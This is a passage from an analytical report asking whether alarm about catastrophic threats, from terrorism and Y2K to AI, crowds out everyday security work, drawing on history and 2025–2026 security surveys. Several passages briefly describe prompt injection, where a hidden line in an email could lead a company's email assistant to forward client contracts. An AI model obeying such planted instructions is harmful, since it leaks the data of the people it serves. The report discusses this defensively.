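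FEMA's hurricane planning was also underfunded. For fiscal year 2004 the agency asked for $100 million for catastrophic planning, and DHS refused, according to the Senate report's chapter *The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)*. In July 2004, FEMA held an exercise about a fictional "Hurricane Pam" that flooded New Orleans, but it had to cut other programmes to pay for it. A second round, on subjects including transportation, communications and security, was due to begin in April 2005 but never got funding. FEMA spent a total of $1.5 million on the Pam sessions, about one two-thousandth of the terrorism grants for 2004 alone.

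### How much the shift explains

Emergency managers had predicted trouble, so their criticism wasn't just hindsight. In April 2005 David Liebersbach, president of the National Emergency Management Association, told a House subcommittee that if the hurricanes of 2004 came again in five years, "we will fail the way we are going". He thought the 2004 response had succeeded because of older programmes, whose benefits he expected to fade.

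FEMA had changed in ways that fit his warning. It once had a national response team of about 125 hand-picked people who regularly trained together. According to *A Failure of Initiative*, the team's funding ran out after 2002, and it lost its dedicated communications equipment and stopped training. When Katrina struck, FEMA had about 500 vacancies and acting directors in eight of its ten regions.

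This comparison of one agency before and after 2001 is the main support for blaming the shift, but FEMA had already been declining in some respects. It stopped holding large-scale exercises in 1998, and its exercise budget fell by more than 90% over ten years. When Hurricane Andrew struck in 1992, officials wrongly assumed at first that it had spared heavily populated areas, and officials made the same mistake with Katrina. The Senate committee concluded that FEMA "has never been prepared" for a catastrophe on Katrina's scale. FEMA did no planning specifically for catastrophes before 2001, so even the underfunded Pam exercise was an improvement.

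Officials also disagreed about whether FEMA had lost money. Michael Brown, its director, testified that DHS had taken $77.9 million from the agency between fiscal years 2003 and 2005, cutting its discretionary spending by 14.8%. DHS's chief financial officer conceded only $25 million, and DHS's deputy secretary described the charges as FEMA's share of common costs such as copier maintenance. FEMA's acting chief operating officer said the agency could no longer afford, because of these charges, to fill posts when people left.

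Florida is a useful comparison because it dealt with the same FEMA and federal grant programmes. When Hurricane Wilma hit in October 2005, Florida supplied much of its own relief goods and managed its own logistics. After Hurricane Isabel in 2003, a much weaker storm, North Carolina needed federal supplies immediately. A national focus on terrorism can't easily explain this difference. Neither storm flooded a major city, though, so Florida might have struggled with Katrina too.

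The Senate committee blamed many things that had little to do with terrorism, including badly designed levees, inexperienced FEMA leaders and a mayor who didn't order a mandatory evacuation until the day before the storm. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says to Scrap FEMA* reports that the committee also accused the Bush administration of focusing on terrorism at the expense of disaster preparedness. That focus probably explains the lopsided exercises and some of the neglected planning much better than the flooding or the late evacuation. The terrorism scare increased the money for ordinary disasters but seems to have diverted some attention and skilled work away from them.

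Preparing more for attacks was reasonable because, as Birkland (2009) points out, attention to terrorism was arguably too low before September 11. But DHS could have done so while still paying for the second round of the Hurricane Pam exercise.

### Smallpox vaccination after the anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators, and five people died. Congress gave the federal health department $940 million for bioterrorism preparedness the following year. Smallpox no longer occurs naturally, but in December 2002 the government launched a vaccination campaign in case an attacker had the virus. It planned to vaccinate about 500,000 volunteer health workers, and then as many as 10 million other health and emergency workers.

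Smallpox vaccination began on 24 January 2003 in only one state. GAO's *Smallpox Vaccination* found that the schedule placed heavy demands on health agencies and that the campaign had reached about 6% of its first-stage target by the tenth week. That September, Firehouse's *Smallpox Vaccination Program Fizzles* (2003) put the total at only about 38,000 health workers.

The campaign took a lot of staff time for so few vaccinations. Health departments had to teach workers to use a two-pronged needle and recognize complications. They had already spent most of the $940 million, according to California Healthline's *New York Times Examines Impact of Smallpox Vaccination Plan on Public Health*. Lloyd Novick, who led New York State's association of county health officials, said, "We have to transfer staff from other functions to do this."

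Infection Control Today's *NACCHO Official Says Unfunded Smallpox Vaccination Program Hurts Readiness* describes a web survey of local agencies by the National Association of County and City Health Officials. More than 58% of the 718 respondents said that smallpox work was hurting their other preparations for bioterrorism. They worried about falling behind on ricin, dirty bombs and anthrax, the weapon that had started the scare. Preparing for one feared threat can therefore weaken preparation for another, even within the same programme.

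Routine work suffered as well. *Local agencies say smallpox vaccinations hurting other efforts* reports that about half of the agencies said planning for bioterrorism had taken away from their other public health programmes. But the association also found that 37% of agencies thought the new bioterrorism money had helped their other programmes. Both could be true in the same department if, for example, a grant paid for a new epidemiologist while the nurses who usually gave childhood vaccines were away at smallpox training.

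These surveys have no comparison group, and the agencies had a reason to emphasize the strain because the association's director presented the results to senators who help set health budgets. Eight states accounted for about half of the people vaccinated by the tenth week. Researchers could have run a better test by checking whether routine vaccinations or restaurant inspections fell further in those states than in the others.

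The National Academies' *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) cites an earlier expert committee's alarm that some of the new money had gone "from multipurpose infrastructure building to single-agent preparedness". Laboratories are multipurpose infrastructure because their staff and machines can test for many diseases. The US Laboratory Response Network, founded in 1999, exists partly to detect biological weapons. When mpox spread in 2022, the network's laboratories did much of the early testing, using a test that detects relatives of the smallpox virus. Doctors also used a vaccine that the government had helped develop and stockpile in case of a smallpox attack.

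Mpox is a favourable example because it is so closely related to smallpox, yet the network still couldn't meet demand until commercial laboratories joined. The benefit also took almost twenty years to appear on that scale, whereas the vaccination campaign took nurses away from other work within weeks. A survey in 2003 could therefore measure the crowding out but would have missed most of the spillover.

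### The Y2K repairs and September 11

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. Software errors were familiar, but as Thomas (2017) explains, this one could make many systems fail at once. Auditors insisted that companies either get assurances about their essential systems or replace them. To do this properly, a bank had to find out which systems it had, decide which it couldn't work without, test them, and plan what staff would do if they failed anyway.

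The Y2K date repairs were useful only once, but the inventory and the continuity plan, which sets out how to keep a business running during a disruption, could help with anything that stopped the computers. New consultancies and programmers who came out of retirement did some of the work, so existing staff didn't have to do everything. Many firms froze changes to their systems in late 1999, however, which delayed some other work.

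The September 11 attacks tested companies' Y2K plans less than two years later. Computerworld's *Y2K plans aided in recovery, but more planning needed* (Mearian, 2001) reports that Wall Street had spent $5 billion on Y2K, and that IT managers said the spending was now paying off. John McCarthy, a former deputy director of the government's Y2K information centre, said financial firms wouldn't have been as well prepared without Y2K. He thought it had moved continuity planning from the IT "trenches" to senior management.

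Other accounts also link Y2K planning to the response on September 11, 2001. The Federal Reserve's vice chairman had led a committee on Y2K, and an account quoted in Pack's *An unexpected benefit from the Y2K IT scare* says its work became a "windfall of emergency planning" that day. BankersOnline's *9/11 IT Success Stories* (2002) notes that airlines, which faced a nationwide shutdown, had already planned for one in case Y2K disabled air traffic control.

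The best reason to believe these accounts is that they also report failures. Firms did well at what they had planned for, but many had never considered the communications and staffing problems that followed the attacks. A major telephone switching centre went down, and callers overloaded the mobile networks. People who were just being generous about an expensive project would probably have credited it with more.

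The evidence is still mostly testimony, some of it second-hand, from people who had spent heavily on Y2K and had reason to want the money to look well spent. Some firms had also improved their emergency plans after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to compare how quickly firms with thorough Y2K programmes and firms with minimal ones recovered, accounting for their earlier plans, and none of these accounts makes that comparison.

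Preparing for terrorism after September 11 helped companies through a more ordinary emergency, the August 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada. Few companies lost significant data, which *Sept. 11 Eased Blackout* (Musich, 2003) attributes to lessons from the attacks. Backups and spare sites work the same way whether terrorists or a faulty power line cut the electricity.

### Warnings of a cyber Pearl Harbor

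In October 2012 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" in which attackers might derail trains, contaminate water supplies and shut down power grids. In their 2019 essay *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, Sean Lawson and Michael Middleton traced the phrase from 1991 to 2016 and found that it consistently meant an attack with catastrophic physical effects. Government officials did the most to spread it, often with little evidence, and the news media mostly repeated their warnings uncritically.

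Lawson and Middleton describe a common argument that fixation on a "cyber Pearl Harbor" drew US attention away from the kind of interference Russia carried out in the 2016 election. The hackers stole the emails of Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman with an ordinary phishing message. The example fits the crowding-out hypothesis well, but the essay examines what people said rather than what organizations spent. Many organizations that never heard warnings of a cyber Pearl Harbor have also fallen for phishing. Showing crowding out would require evidence that security teams neglected phishing because they were preparing for an attack on the grid.

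Lawson and three colleagues also studied public responses in *The Cyber-Doom Effect* (2016), which examined Twitter reactions to *American Blackout*, a television drama about a cyberattack that cuts off the country's electricity. They drew on a theory that frightened people protect themselves only if they believe they can do something effective. Otherwise, people try to get rid of the fear, for example by deciding that nothing can be done. The researchers concluded that stories of cyber-doom risk making people fatalistic. People who tweet about a television drama may not resemble the public, and they may resemble CISOs even less, because a CISO's job is to act. But a director who hears only that AI could shut down the grid, and nothing about what the company can change, could react the same way.

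The effect on policy was better. Panetta urged Congress to pass a cybersecurity bill, but the Senate blocked it the following month. In February 2013 President Obama instead issued an executive order on protecting critical infrastructure, and a year later the government published a voluntary cybersecurity framework. Hajizada and colleagues used that framework's five functions to count companies' security products. Officials had justified action by citing threats to trains and power grids, but the framework helps a company organize its defences against phishing as much as against an attack on the grid.

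Panetta's speech may not have made much difference to the framework. The government was already working on cybersecurity policy, and was also motivated by thefts of business secrets. The framework came with no funding, and most companies had no legal duty to use it. It is an example of a scare producing a general-purpose tool, but it doesn't show how many companies became safer.

### What separated crowding out from spillover

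The table compares the responses by how they were likely to affect ordinary hazards. The judgements in the last column are rough.

| Response | Usefulness against ordinary hazards | Limits on spending | Time allowed | Effect on ordinary hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism grants | High for most capabilities | Had to serve terrorism preparedness | Yearly grants | More equipment, less planning |
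| Smallpox vaccination | Low | One disease, with little extra money | Weeks or months | Crowding out |
| Public health laboratories | High | Bioterrorism, but many possible uses | Years | Mostly spillover |
| Y2K repairs | High for inventories and plans | Firms chose | Years, with a fixed deadline | Mostly spillover |
| Cybersecurity framework | High | None, and no money | A year to write | Probably some spillover |

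Shared controls seem to be necessary for much spillover, but the terrorism grants show that they aren't sufficient. Thirty of the 36 capabilities applied to any disaster, yet emergency managers still couldn't get boats or hold enough hurricane exercises. DHS officials insisted that the grants allowed dual use. Suzanne Mencer, who had run the grants office, said that some local officials saw the references to weapons of mass destruction and wrongly thought the rules excluded ordinary equipment. Even if she was right, a city with a small staff may not have had time to argue about the rules, so an earmark can discourage useful spending that it permits.

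Earmarks can protect ordinary work too. If DHS had reserved $20 million a year for hurricane planning, the second round of Pam could have gone ahead whatever was in the news. A company could similarly reserve staff hours for reviewing its email assistant and not let anyone reassign those hours after a frightening article.

Haste makes it harder to find controls that serve two purposes, because finding them takes thought. Banks had years to prepare for Y2K and could bring in retired programmers, while health departments had weeks to start vaccinating against smallpox and used the nurses they already had. But the smallpox campaign was also narrow and short of money, so it is unclear from these cases how much of the harm came from haste. Even a rushed campaign might have done a lot of good if it had backed up every hospital's records.

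These cases are also a biased sample. People study Katrina because the response failed, and they tell stories about Y2K plans because the plans proved unexpectedly useful. If a scare led organizations to buy equipment they never used, and no disaster exposed what they had neglected, there would be few records of it. The cases are therefore better evidence of how crowding out and spillover happen than of how often they happen.

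For a company, the closest equivalent to the smallpox campaign would be an order to install one "AI threat" product by the end of the quarter with existing staff. The equivalent of Y2K would be a request from its auditors, well in advance, for a list of every AI tool, what each can access and what the company would do without it. That list would include the email assistant even if the auditors were worried only about the power grid.

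## What companies say they fear, fund and control

Surveys of security leaders cover thousands of organizations, unlike the histories of Hurricane Katrina and Y2K, but collect much less detail about each one. In 2025 and 2026, consulting firms, security vendors and industry associations asked these leaders which threats worried them, where their budgets were going and which controls they had. If catastrophic framing were widely crowding out everyday work, companies might worry less about leaks, spend less on preventing them, or take longer to put controls in place against them than they otherwise would.

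### Attacks on AI systems reach the top of the list

The accounting and consulting firm PwC surveys executives about cybersecurity every year. For its *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026), it questioned 3,934 executives from 71 countries between May and July 2026. Half of security leaders named attacks on AI systems among the cyber threats their organizations were least prepared for. Cloud threats came next (40%), followed by breaches at suppliers and other third parties (34%) and ransomware (33%). A year earlier, according to PwC's *New world, new rules*, cloud threats came first (33%) and attacks on connected products second (28%).

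In 2025 PwC asked security leaders to pick their top three threats. In 2026 it asked for their top five, according to Markovic (2026), in *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list*. This change makes it harder to tell whether attacks on AI systems overtook cloud threats within a year, as they seem to have. Letting people name more threats raises nearly every percentage, so the rise in cloud threats from 33% to 40% doesn't show that anyone felt less prepared for them.

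The list of threats seems to have changed too. None of the 12 threats in PwC's 2025 chart is an attack on AI systems. The 2026 list was probably longer. If everyone ranked five threats, the percentages must add up to 500, which takes at least 15 threats when the fourth is at only 33%. Attacks on AI systems might have come first in 2025 as well if PwC had listed them.

A threat's rank depends less on how many threats people can pick. Ransomware rose from eighth place to fourth, while quantum computing fell from fourth to seventh and connected products dropped out of the top four. Criminals have used ransomware for many years, so its rise doesn't suggest that AI was distracting people from familiar threats.

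Attacks on AI systems include prompt injection, which can be as small as a hidden line in a sales email, so the 50% also shouldn't be read as fear of catastrophe. PwC asked separately about attacks in which criminals use AI, and 53% of security and risk leaders felt least prepared for autonomous botnets, large networks of hijacked computers that AI directs. Almost as many (52%) named data poisoning, in which an attacker slips misleading records into the data that a model learns from, so the leaders as a group felt unprepared for more than mass attacks.

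AI was already a leading concern before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 19 March, the research firm ETR (2026) reported that protecting generative AI had overtaken cloud security as the top security budget priority among 517 security-focused technology leaders. Anthropic announced Mythos after that report and before PwC began its 2026 survey, so the announcement may have increased the existing alarm.

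PwC also asked about preparedness, which is hard to separate from fear. It surveyed 4,042 executives for its *2025 Global Digital Trust Insights* and found that organizations felt least prepared for the threats that concerned them most, such as cloud risks and third-party breaches. Being unprepared for a threat is a good reason to worry about it. Threats with weak controls will therefore always top a list of those that companies feel least prepared for, whatever caused the weakness.

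### Larger budgets and unfinished data protection

In 2026, 84% of the security and finance leaders in PwC's survey expected larger cyber budgets. PwC also asked about seven measures for protecting data, including data-loss prevention and classification (labelling information by sensitivity). Only 5% of organizations had put all seven in place everywhere.

| PwC's findings | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
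| Expect a larger cyber budget | 78% | 84% |
| Data classification in place everywhere | 50% | 49% |
| Loss prevention in place across main exit routes | 48% | 48% |
| All seven data measures in place everywhere | 6% or 7% | 5% |

PwC describes the 5% as a fall from 7%, but its own 2025 report put the figure at 6%. In 2025, 2,395 people answered this question. If about as many answered in 2026, chance alone would rarely change the result by more than 1.3 percentage points. A fall from 6% to 5% could easily be sampling noise, but a fall from 7% would be hard to explain that way. This calculation treats the respondents as a random sample of companies, so it understates the uncertainty.

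The all-seven figure can also fall easily without any company removing a protection, because a company that adopts a new AI tool no longer qualifies until it has extended every measure to that tool. Classification and loss prevention, the two measures that the most companies had finished in 2025, hardly changed.

Crowding out and slow implementation would look almost the same in these figures. If a frightened board sends the security team to plan for an AI-driven shutdown, the company's loss-prevention software keeps running, but the team postpones extending it to more departments. The share of companies that have finished then stays flat, as it would if the work were just slow. In 2025, 33% of respondents had loss prevention in only parts of their organization, and another 14% planned to introduce it within a year. A year later, the share that had finished was still 48%. Different people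 answered each time, but few of those plans seem to have been completed.

PwC could test for crowding out by checking whether companies that ranked attacks on AI systems highest had made less progress on data protection than similar companies. Without that comparison, slow implementation is the better-supported explanation, because data protection remained a priority for companies. 51% of respondents said data protection and trust was influencing their spending for the coming year, compared with 46% for AI-enabled attacks and 45% for the security of AI and autonomous agents. PwC's summary for Irish readers (2026) ranks data protection third among budget priorities worldwide, with 39% naming it, up from fourth in 2025.

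The consulting firm BCG found much the same in a March 2026 survey of 302 security leaders, conducted before the Mythos announcement. Data security ranked second, after cloud and container security, among the products on which companies planned to spend more (*Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster*, 2026).

Larger budgets may not buy many more controls. Most of the 78% who expected an increase in 2025 expected 10% or less, and BCG notes that established vendors are charging more for products with AI features. Planned increases also can't have paid for the controls that companies report today.

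Much of the money labelled "AI" doesn't protect AI tools either. PwC's 2025 report describes the top budget priority as using AI to improve a company's defences, for example by searching for intruders. A tool that does this may do nothing to limit what the email assistant can open. EY, another accounting and consulting firm, reports that 9% of senior security leaders put at least a quarter of their security budget into AI tools for defence, and that this share is expected to reach 48% within two years.

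Whether this shift takes money away from everyday work depends on how fast budgets and prices rise. Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on security, including $1 million on AI tools. If its budget grows by 12% a year, the rate BCG reports for 2025, it will reach about $12.5 million in two years. Putting a quarter of that into AI tools would leave $9.4 million for everything else, up from $9 million. If prices outpace that increase, or if the budget doesn't grow, the company will have to cut something. In BCG's survey, 49% of security leaders expected AI adoption to raise spending for a year or two before growth returned to normal, while 18% expected it mainly to move money between categories.

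### Worries without matching controls

A company can plan to spend money on a hazard and still have no control against it. BCG asked security leaders which measures from a list they were using to protect AI systems. Only 16% were using software that detects prompt injection, while 27% were trying it out and 44% had it "on radar". The figures for monitoring shadow AI were similar, at 19%, 24% and 44% respectively.

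Only 70 people answered this question, so the 16% is about 11 people. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 26%. Even at the top of that range, about three in four companies would lack the software.

A company can sensibly restrict its email assistant before adding detection software, as David C of the National Cyber Security Centre advises, because software that catches one hidden instruction may miss the next. But few of BCG's respondents seem to have set such restrictions. Only 17% had guardrails on what AI agents (AI systems that take actions by themselves) could do, and only 23% monitored or logged their agents.

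The lack of controls probably led to harm. BCG's respondents reported an average of 25 leaks of sensitive data to generative AI tools in the past year, though a few companies with very many leaks could account for much of that average. Companies using at least seven of the listed measures were less likely to report significant harm from leaks, shadow AI or exploited AI vulnerabilities than those using three or fewer. However, these groups contained only 18 and 26 people, and a well-run company may have both more controls and fewer incidents for other reasons.

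The security specialists Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu compared worries and controls more directly. They asked over 300 security professionals about AI assets, the parts of an AI system that a company might need to protect. Zeltser (2026) writes in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* that respondents most often worried about runtime data and agent identities. Runtime data is the prompts, retrieved documents and memory that an agent works from, and agent identities are the credentials that give an agent access to tools and data. In the email example, the stranger's sales pitch is runtime data, and the login that opens the company's shared drive is an agent identity.

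Runtime data and agent identities were also among the assets least likely to have dedicated controls, which Zeltser defines as controls set up specifically for that asset. They may still have had some protection, since respondents most often secured AI with general tools they already owned and least often with products made specifically for AI. But because respondents were still so worried, Zeltser suspects that the existing controls aren't yet adequate.

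AI-generated code was the most widespread asset in the same survey, but almost nobody named it as their main worry. Fewer than half of the organizations with such code had a dedicated control for it, though these controls were still more common than controls for the runtime data and agent identities that worried people most. Companies have checked code for decades and already own tools for it, and this may affect which assets they protect more than worry does.

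Companies also tend to write rules before they test whether their AI tools are safe. IANS, a security research firm, surveyed 113 CISOs in the first half of 2026. Its *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* reports that 66% of CISOs had a dedicated AI policy, but 71% hadn't tested their AI systems. A company could test the email assistant by sending it a few messages with hidden instructions and seeing whether it obeys them. IANS also found that 74% of AI environments pull in data through external connectors, any of which could bring in text that a stranger wrote.

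Data exposure was by far the most common worry in the Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of Cloud and AI for Financial Services 2026* (2026). Between 15 January and 1 March 2026, the Alliance, an industry association, collected 340 responses from people working in financial services. Respondents named what they saw as the three greatest security risks of using AI. The table shows some of their answers.

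| Security risk when using AI | Share naming it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Sensitive data leaking through prompts, files or chat history | 61% |
| Excessive permissions for AI agents and tools | 33% |
| Theft of data through tools that retrieve documents for AI | 27% |
| Prompt injection or jailbreaks causing harmful actions | 19% |
| Deepfakes and other AI-assisted deception | 16% |
| AI-driven attacks that evade detection | 12% |

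One CISO told the Alliance that employees who didn't know their company's AI policy had put customer records into a public chatbot to reconcile them. The security team noticed quickly. This is ordinary data exposure, and five times as many people chose data leakage as chose AI-driven attacks that evade detection.

The 19% for prompt injection probably understates concern about its consequences. Someone worried that a hidden line might make the email assistant forward client contracts could reasonably have chosen leakage, excessive permissions or data theft instead. Respondents could choose only three risks, so many would have had to leave out prompt injection even if it worried them.

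### Why misdirected fear is unlikely to be the main cause

The surveys suggest that misdirected fear does not explain why companies lack controls against data exposure, because their security leaders already worry about it. Data leakage was the top AI worry in financial services, and data protection was the most common influence on spending in PwC's survey. Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of AI Security and Governance* (2025), based on a separate global survey, also found that data exposure was the leading concern.

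Yet only about half of the organizations in PwC's survey had finished classifying their data. TechInformed reports that just 15% of organizations had configured and enforced loss-prevention controls for AI, according to a Cybersecurity Insiders survey conducted for a report by the security vendor Check Point. If a company already worries about leaks and wants to spend money on preventing them, making it worry less about catastrophe and more about leaks is unlikely to produce the missing controls, so something else must be delaying them in many companies.

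This argument concerns only worry, but a scare can also crowd out everyday work by taking up time. A CISO can rank data leakage first in a survey and then spend the next month answering the board's questions about the power grid. None of these surveys measured how many hours security teams took from everyday work to deal with a more vivid threat, which is the data needed to test the earlier model of crowding out.

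The respondents also mostly worked in security or related jobs. Directors, who control the money, may be more interested in catastrophe. The Alliance's survey provides only indirect evidence about them. In it, 43% of respondents said senior leaders strongly supported cloud security, and another 38% reported moderate support. Senior leaders are therefore unlikely to be generally uninterested in security, but they can support it and still ask for the wrong things.

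The evidence about worry and controls often comes from different companies. The banks and insurers in the Alliance's survey may have better data protection than the companies in BCG's. PwC's survey and Zeltser and Yu's are more useful because each covers both subjects, but their published results compare overall percentages, which don't show whether the companies that worried about leaks lacked the controls against them.

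The argument is weaker for prompt injection. Only 19% of the Alliance's respondents put it in their top three, so some companies may lack controls because they don't worry about it enough. They may be distracted, or prompt injection may still be unfamiliar to them.

### What else could be delaying the controls

A shortage of skilled staff would help explain why companies write AI policies but don't test or enforce them. A few managers can agree on a policy in a week, but testing an AI assistant takes someone who knows how to attack it, and enforcing a policy takes regular work. The table compares the share of organizations that had written rules or formal processes with the share that had a more practical safeguard.

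| Survey | Rules or processes | Practical safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| BCG | 41% had formal AI governance | 16% used prompt injection detection |
| IANS | 66% had an AI policy | 29% had tested their AI security |
| Check Point | 45% had documented AI security policies | 14% enforced and audited them |

Security leaders report a lack of skills. In PwC's 2026 survey, 44% of CISOs named a lack of skills in overseeing AI as a top barrier to giving AI agents more autonomy in security work. In PwC's *AI emerges as the top cybersecurity investment priority for companies* (2025), 50% of respondents cited a lack of knowledge about using AI for defence and 41% cited a lack of relevant skills. In the Alliance's financial survey, 45% said a lack of AI expertise was a barrier to adopting AI.

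But these answers concern using AI more widely, and a company may need different skills to restrict what its email assistant can open. The Alliance's question about barriers to new cloud security capabilities is more relevant. In response, 28% named a shortage of staff or skills, and 45% named "budget limitations and competing priorities". Competing priorities could include a board's sudden interest in AI catastrophe, but the Alliance combined them with a lack of money and didn't ask what they were.

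Even a skilled team may leave a control unfinished if nobody is responsible for it. For example, the IT department may buy an email assistant and the legal department may write the rules for using it before the security team learns about it. In PwC's 2026 survey, 29% of CEOs and security and risk leaders said the technology function was accountable for AI, 26% said a dedicated AI leader or team was, and only 17% named the CISO or the cyber function.

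Zeltser and Yu found that one in eight respondents' organizations hadn't established who was accountable for AI security decisions. In another one in eight, several leaders shared accountability and none had the main responsibility. Respondents in the first group were about twice as likely to report having no dedicated control for any AI asset as those whose CISO was accountable. Zeltser warns that the first group was small. He suspects that many of its organizations hadn't yet made a deliberate decision about how to secure AI, which could explain why they lacked both an owner and controls.

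*CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a survey of 113 CISOs by IANS and the recruitment firm Artico Search. Among CISOs who were optimistic about managing AI risk over the next two years, 74% said their company had clearly defined who owned AI governance, and 41% had a fully staffed security team. Among the pessimists, the figures were 40% and 9%. The survey measured CISOs' confidence, not how well their companies were protected, but it suggests that they consider staffing and clear responsibility important.

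The tools for protecting AI are also immature. In the Check Point survey, only 22% of organizations rated their current web application firewalls, which filter traffic to websites and online services, as effective against prompt injection. Most organizations built their security systems on the assumption that only people would take actions, according to Netskope (2026), though Netskope sells security products and benefits if companies replace those systems. Jake Williams, an IANS faculty member, expects the right tool in 18 months to look unlike anything now on sale. If he is right, some companies are sensibly waiting to buy one.

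Immature tools are a good explanation for the low use of prompt injection detection, but they don't explain unfinished data classification well. Companies were classifying data long before they had AI assistants. The work is slow because someone has to decide who may see each kind of document and apply those decisions to thousands of old files. A company can also restrict an assistant's login without buying a new product.

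In a post for the Cloud Security Alliance, the vendor Orca Security reports a similar pattern in cloud systems, where 99.9% of AI vulnerability alerts with an available fix remain unpatched. The figure may be inflated if Orca's system stops counting an alert once someone fixes the problem, but it still suggests that inventing better tools won't be enough.

Pressure to deploy AI can leave security teams behind even when they have good tools. Someone has to check what each new assistant can open, so a team that works steadily may still protect a smaller share of the company's AI each month. The Alliance found that 62% of respondents' organizations were using AI agents. One respondent described AI use as "exploding" while governance was lacking, as many groups built their own agents. The investment firm Georgian reports in *The Governance Gap* that 52% of the technical decision makers it surveyed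 at large companies said AI adoption was ahead of AI security.

This pressure comes mainly from enthusiasm about AI. Enthusiasm, rather than fear of human extinction, leads a company to hurry out an email assistant to every manager and neglect the assistant's permissions. Fear might even help if it gave the security team a reason to delay the launch until it had checked what the assistant could open.

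The four explanations probably reinforce one another. A company deploys AI quickly, nobody is clearly responsible for securing it, the few people with the right skills are busy, and the products on sale may soon be out of date. The surveys can't show how much each explanation contributes. Pressure to deploy and a shortage of skilled staff time apply most widely, since they could delay both data classification and prompt injection controls. They would also make crowding out more likely by leaving the team no spare time.

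### Weaknesses of the surveys

Almost all of these surveys come from organizations that profit from concern about security. PwC and BCG sell advice, and BCG wrote its article partly for investors. Anjuna, which sells technology for controlling AI agents and protecting their data, commissioned the financial services survey, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Google commissioned the Alliance's 2025 survey. All of them stand to gain from a finding that companies are worried about data and lack the tools to protect it.

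Steve Martano of Artico Search told Lagonsin that most data on AI risk reflect the vendors' side of the market. He presented his own firm's survey as an exception because it drew only on CISOs. But IANS, his firm's partner, also has a commercial interest, since it uses the survey's results to promote a research service for security leaders.

Respondents also may not know what is happening in their own companies. The SANS Institute (2026), a security training organization that helped recruit people for Zeltser and Yu's survey, ran its own AI survey. It found that half of leaders believed their organization had a formal AI programme, while practitioners disagreed. In the Alliance's financial survey, 20% of those who answered a question about AI security incidents reported one, another 21% weren't sure, and nearly a third of all respondents skipped the question.

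Leaders probably overstate their controls more often than they understate them, because few people like to admit that they haven't tested anything. If so, the gap between worry and control is wider than the surveys suggest. The sponsors' interests could also make the gap look wider than it is, for example if a vendor mostly recruits respondents who have already come to it with a problem. The published figures don't show which bias is larger.

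Few of the samples are random. For *State of Cloud and AI for Financial Services*, the Alliance recruited people through its membership, partner organizations and events, and offered a prize draw to those who completed the ten-minute online questionnaire. It advises readers to treat the results as "directional indicators". Members of a cloud security association have probably thought more about leaks than the average bank employee, which could help explain the 61%.

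The answer lists matter even more for the question of distraction. The Alliance's respondents could choose leakage, stolen credentials or deepfakes, but the published options didn't include an AI-driven shutdown of the financial system, let alone human extinction. Someone preoccupied with such a disaster would have had to choose something else. The results therefore show that respondents worried about leakage more than the other listed risks, but can't show whether they worried about it more than catastrophe. Still, 61% considered leakage one of their main risks.

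In *The End of Human Speed Security*, from the software security company Snyk, 73% of respondents feared that AI agents would be used to steal data, and 67% worried about a larger-scale threat, attacks on critical infrastructure. If the same people answered both questions, at least 40% must have worried about both. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that concern about catastrophe need not replace concern about present harms. But Snyk's respondents could apparently choose several fears, so they didn't have to decide which mattered more.

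None of the surveys measured each company's exposure to catastrophic framing. A useful survey would record whether the board had discussed an AI catastrophe in the past three months, how many hours the security team had spent preparing for one, and which planned work it had postponed, and would repeat the questions at the same companies six months later. BCG surveyed security leaders shortly before the Mythos announcement and PwC did so shortly after, but they asked different people different questions, so comparing their results can't isolate the announcement's effect.

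## How companies responded to Claude Mythos in 2026

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to release it to the public. The announcement is the closest thing to a natural test of whether an alarm about AI displaces everyday security work. The news broke on a single day and reached boards within about a week, and security leaders had described their plans in several surveys in the months before. But the test is rough, because nearly every company heard the news at about the same time.

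### The announcement

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. The model also combined several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

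Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic shared Claude Mythos with 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and with more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted them to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that by early June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that it was adding about 150 organizations. In October it moved the members into a wider programme with three levels of access for qualifying security professionals.

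Anthropic warned that other developers would soon have models like Claude Mythos and that the fallout "for economies, public safety, and national security" could be severe. It also saw grounds for optimism, since the same model can help defenders repair their software. Much of the public reaction was gloomier, and it supplied a good deal of the catastrophic framing. Nathan Hamiel, who directs research at the security firm Kudelski Security, described colleagues who were depressed by the news. In *A Reasoned Take On Mythos For Security Leaders*, Hamiel (2026) wrote that people had come away believing in either the end of cybersecurity or a "vulnerability apocalypse".

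### What reached regulators, boards and security teams

On the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of several of the largest US banks to the Treasury to make sure they knew about the risk and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The Bank of Canada met the country's main lenders on 10 April, and the Bank of England was planning a similar meeting. A chief executive who attended such a meeting would probably raise the subject with the board.

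Some of the resulting advice was useful against many kinds of attack. For example, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell wrote a memo that covered the Treasury meeting and recommended access controls and better threat detection, among other steps.

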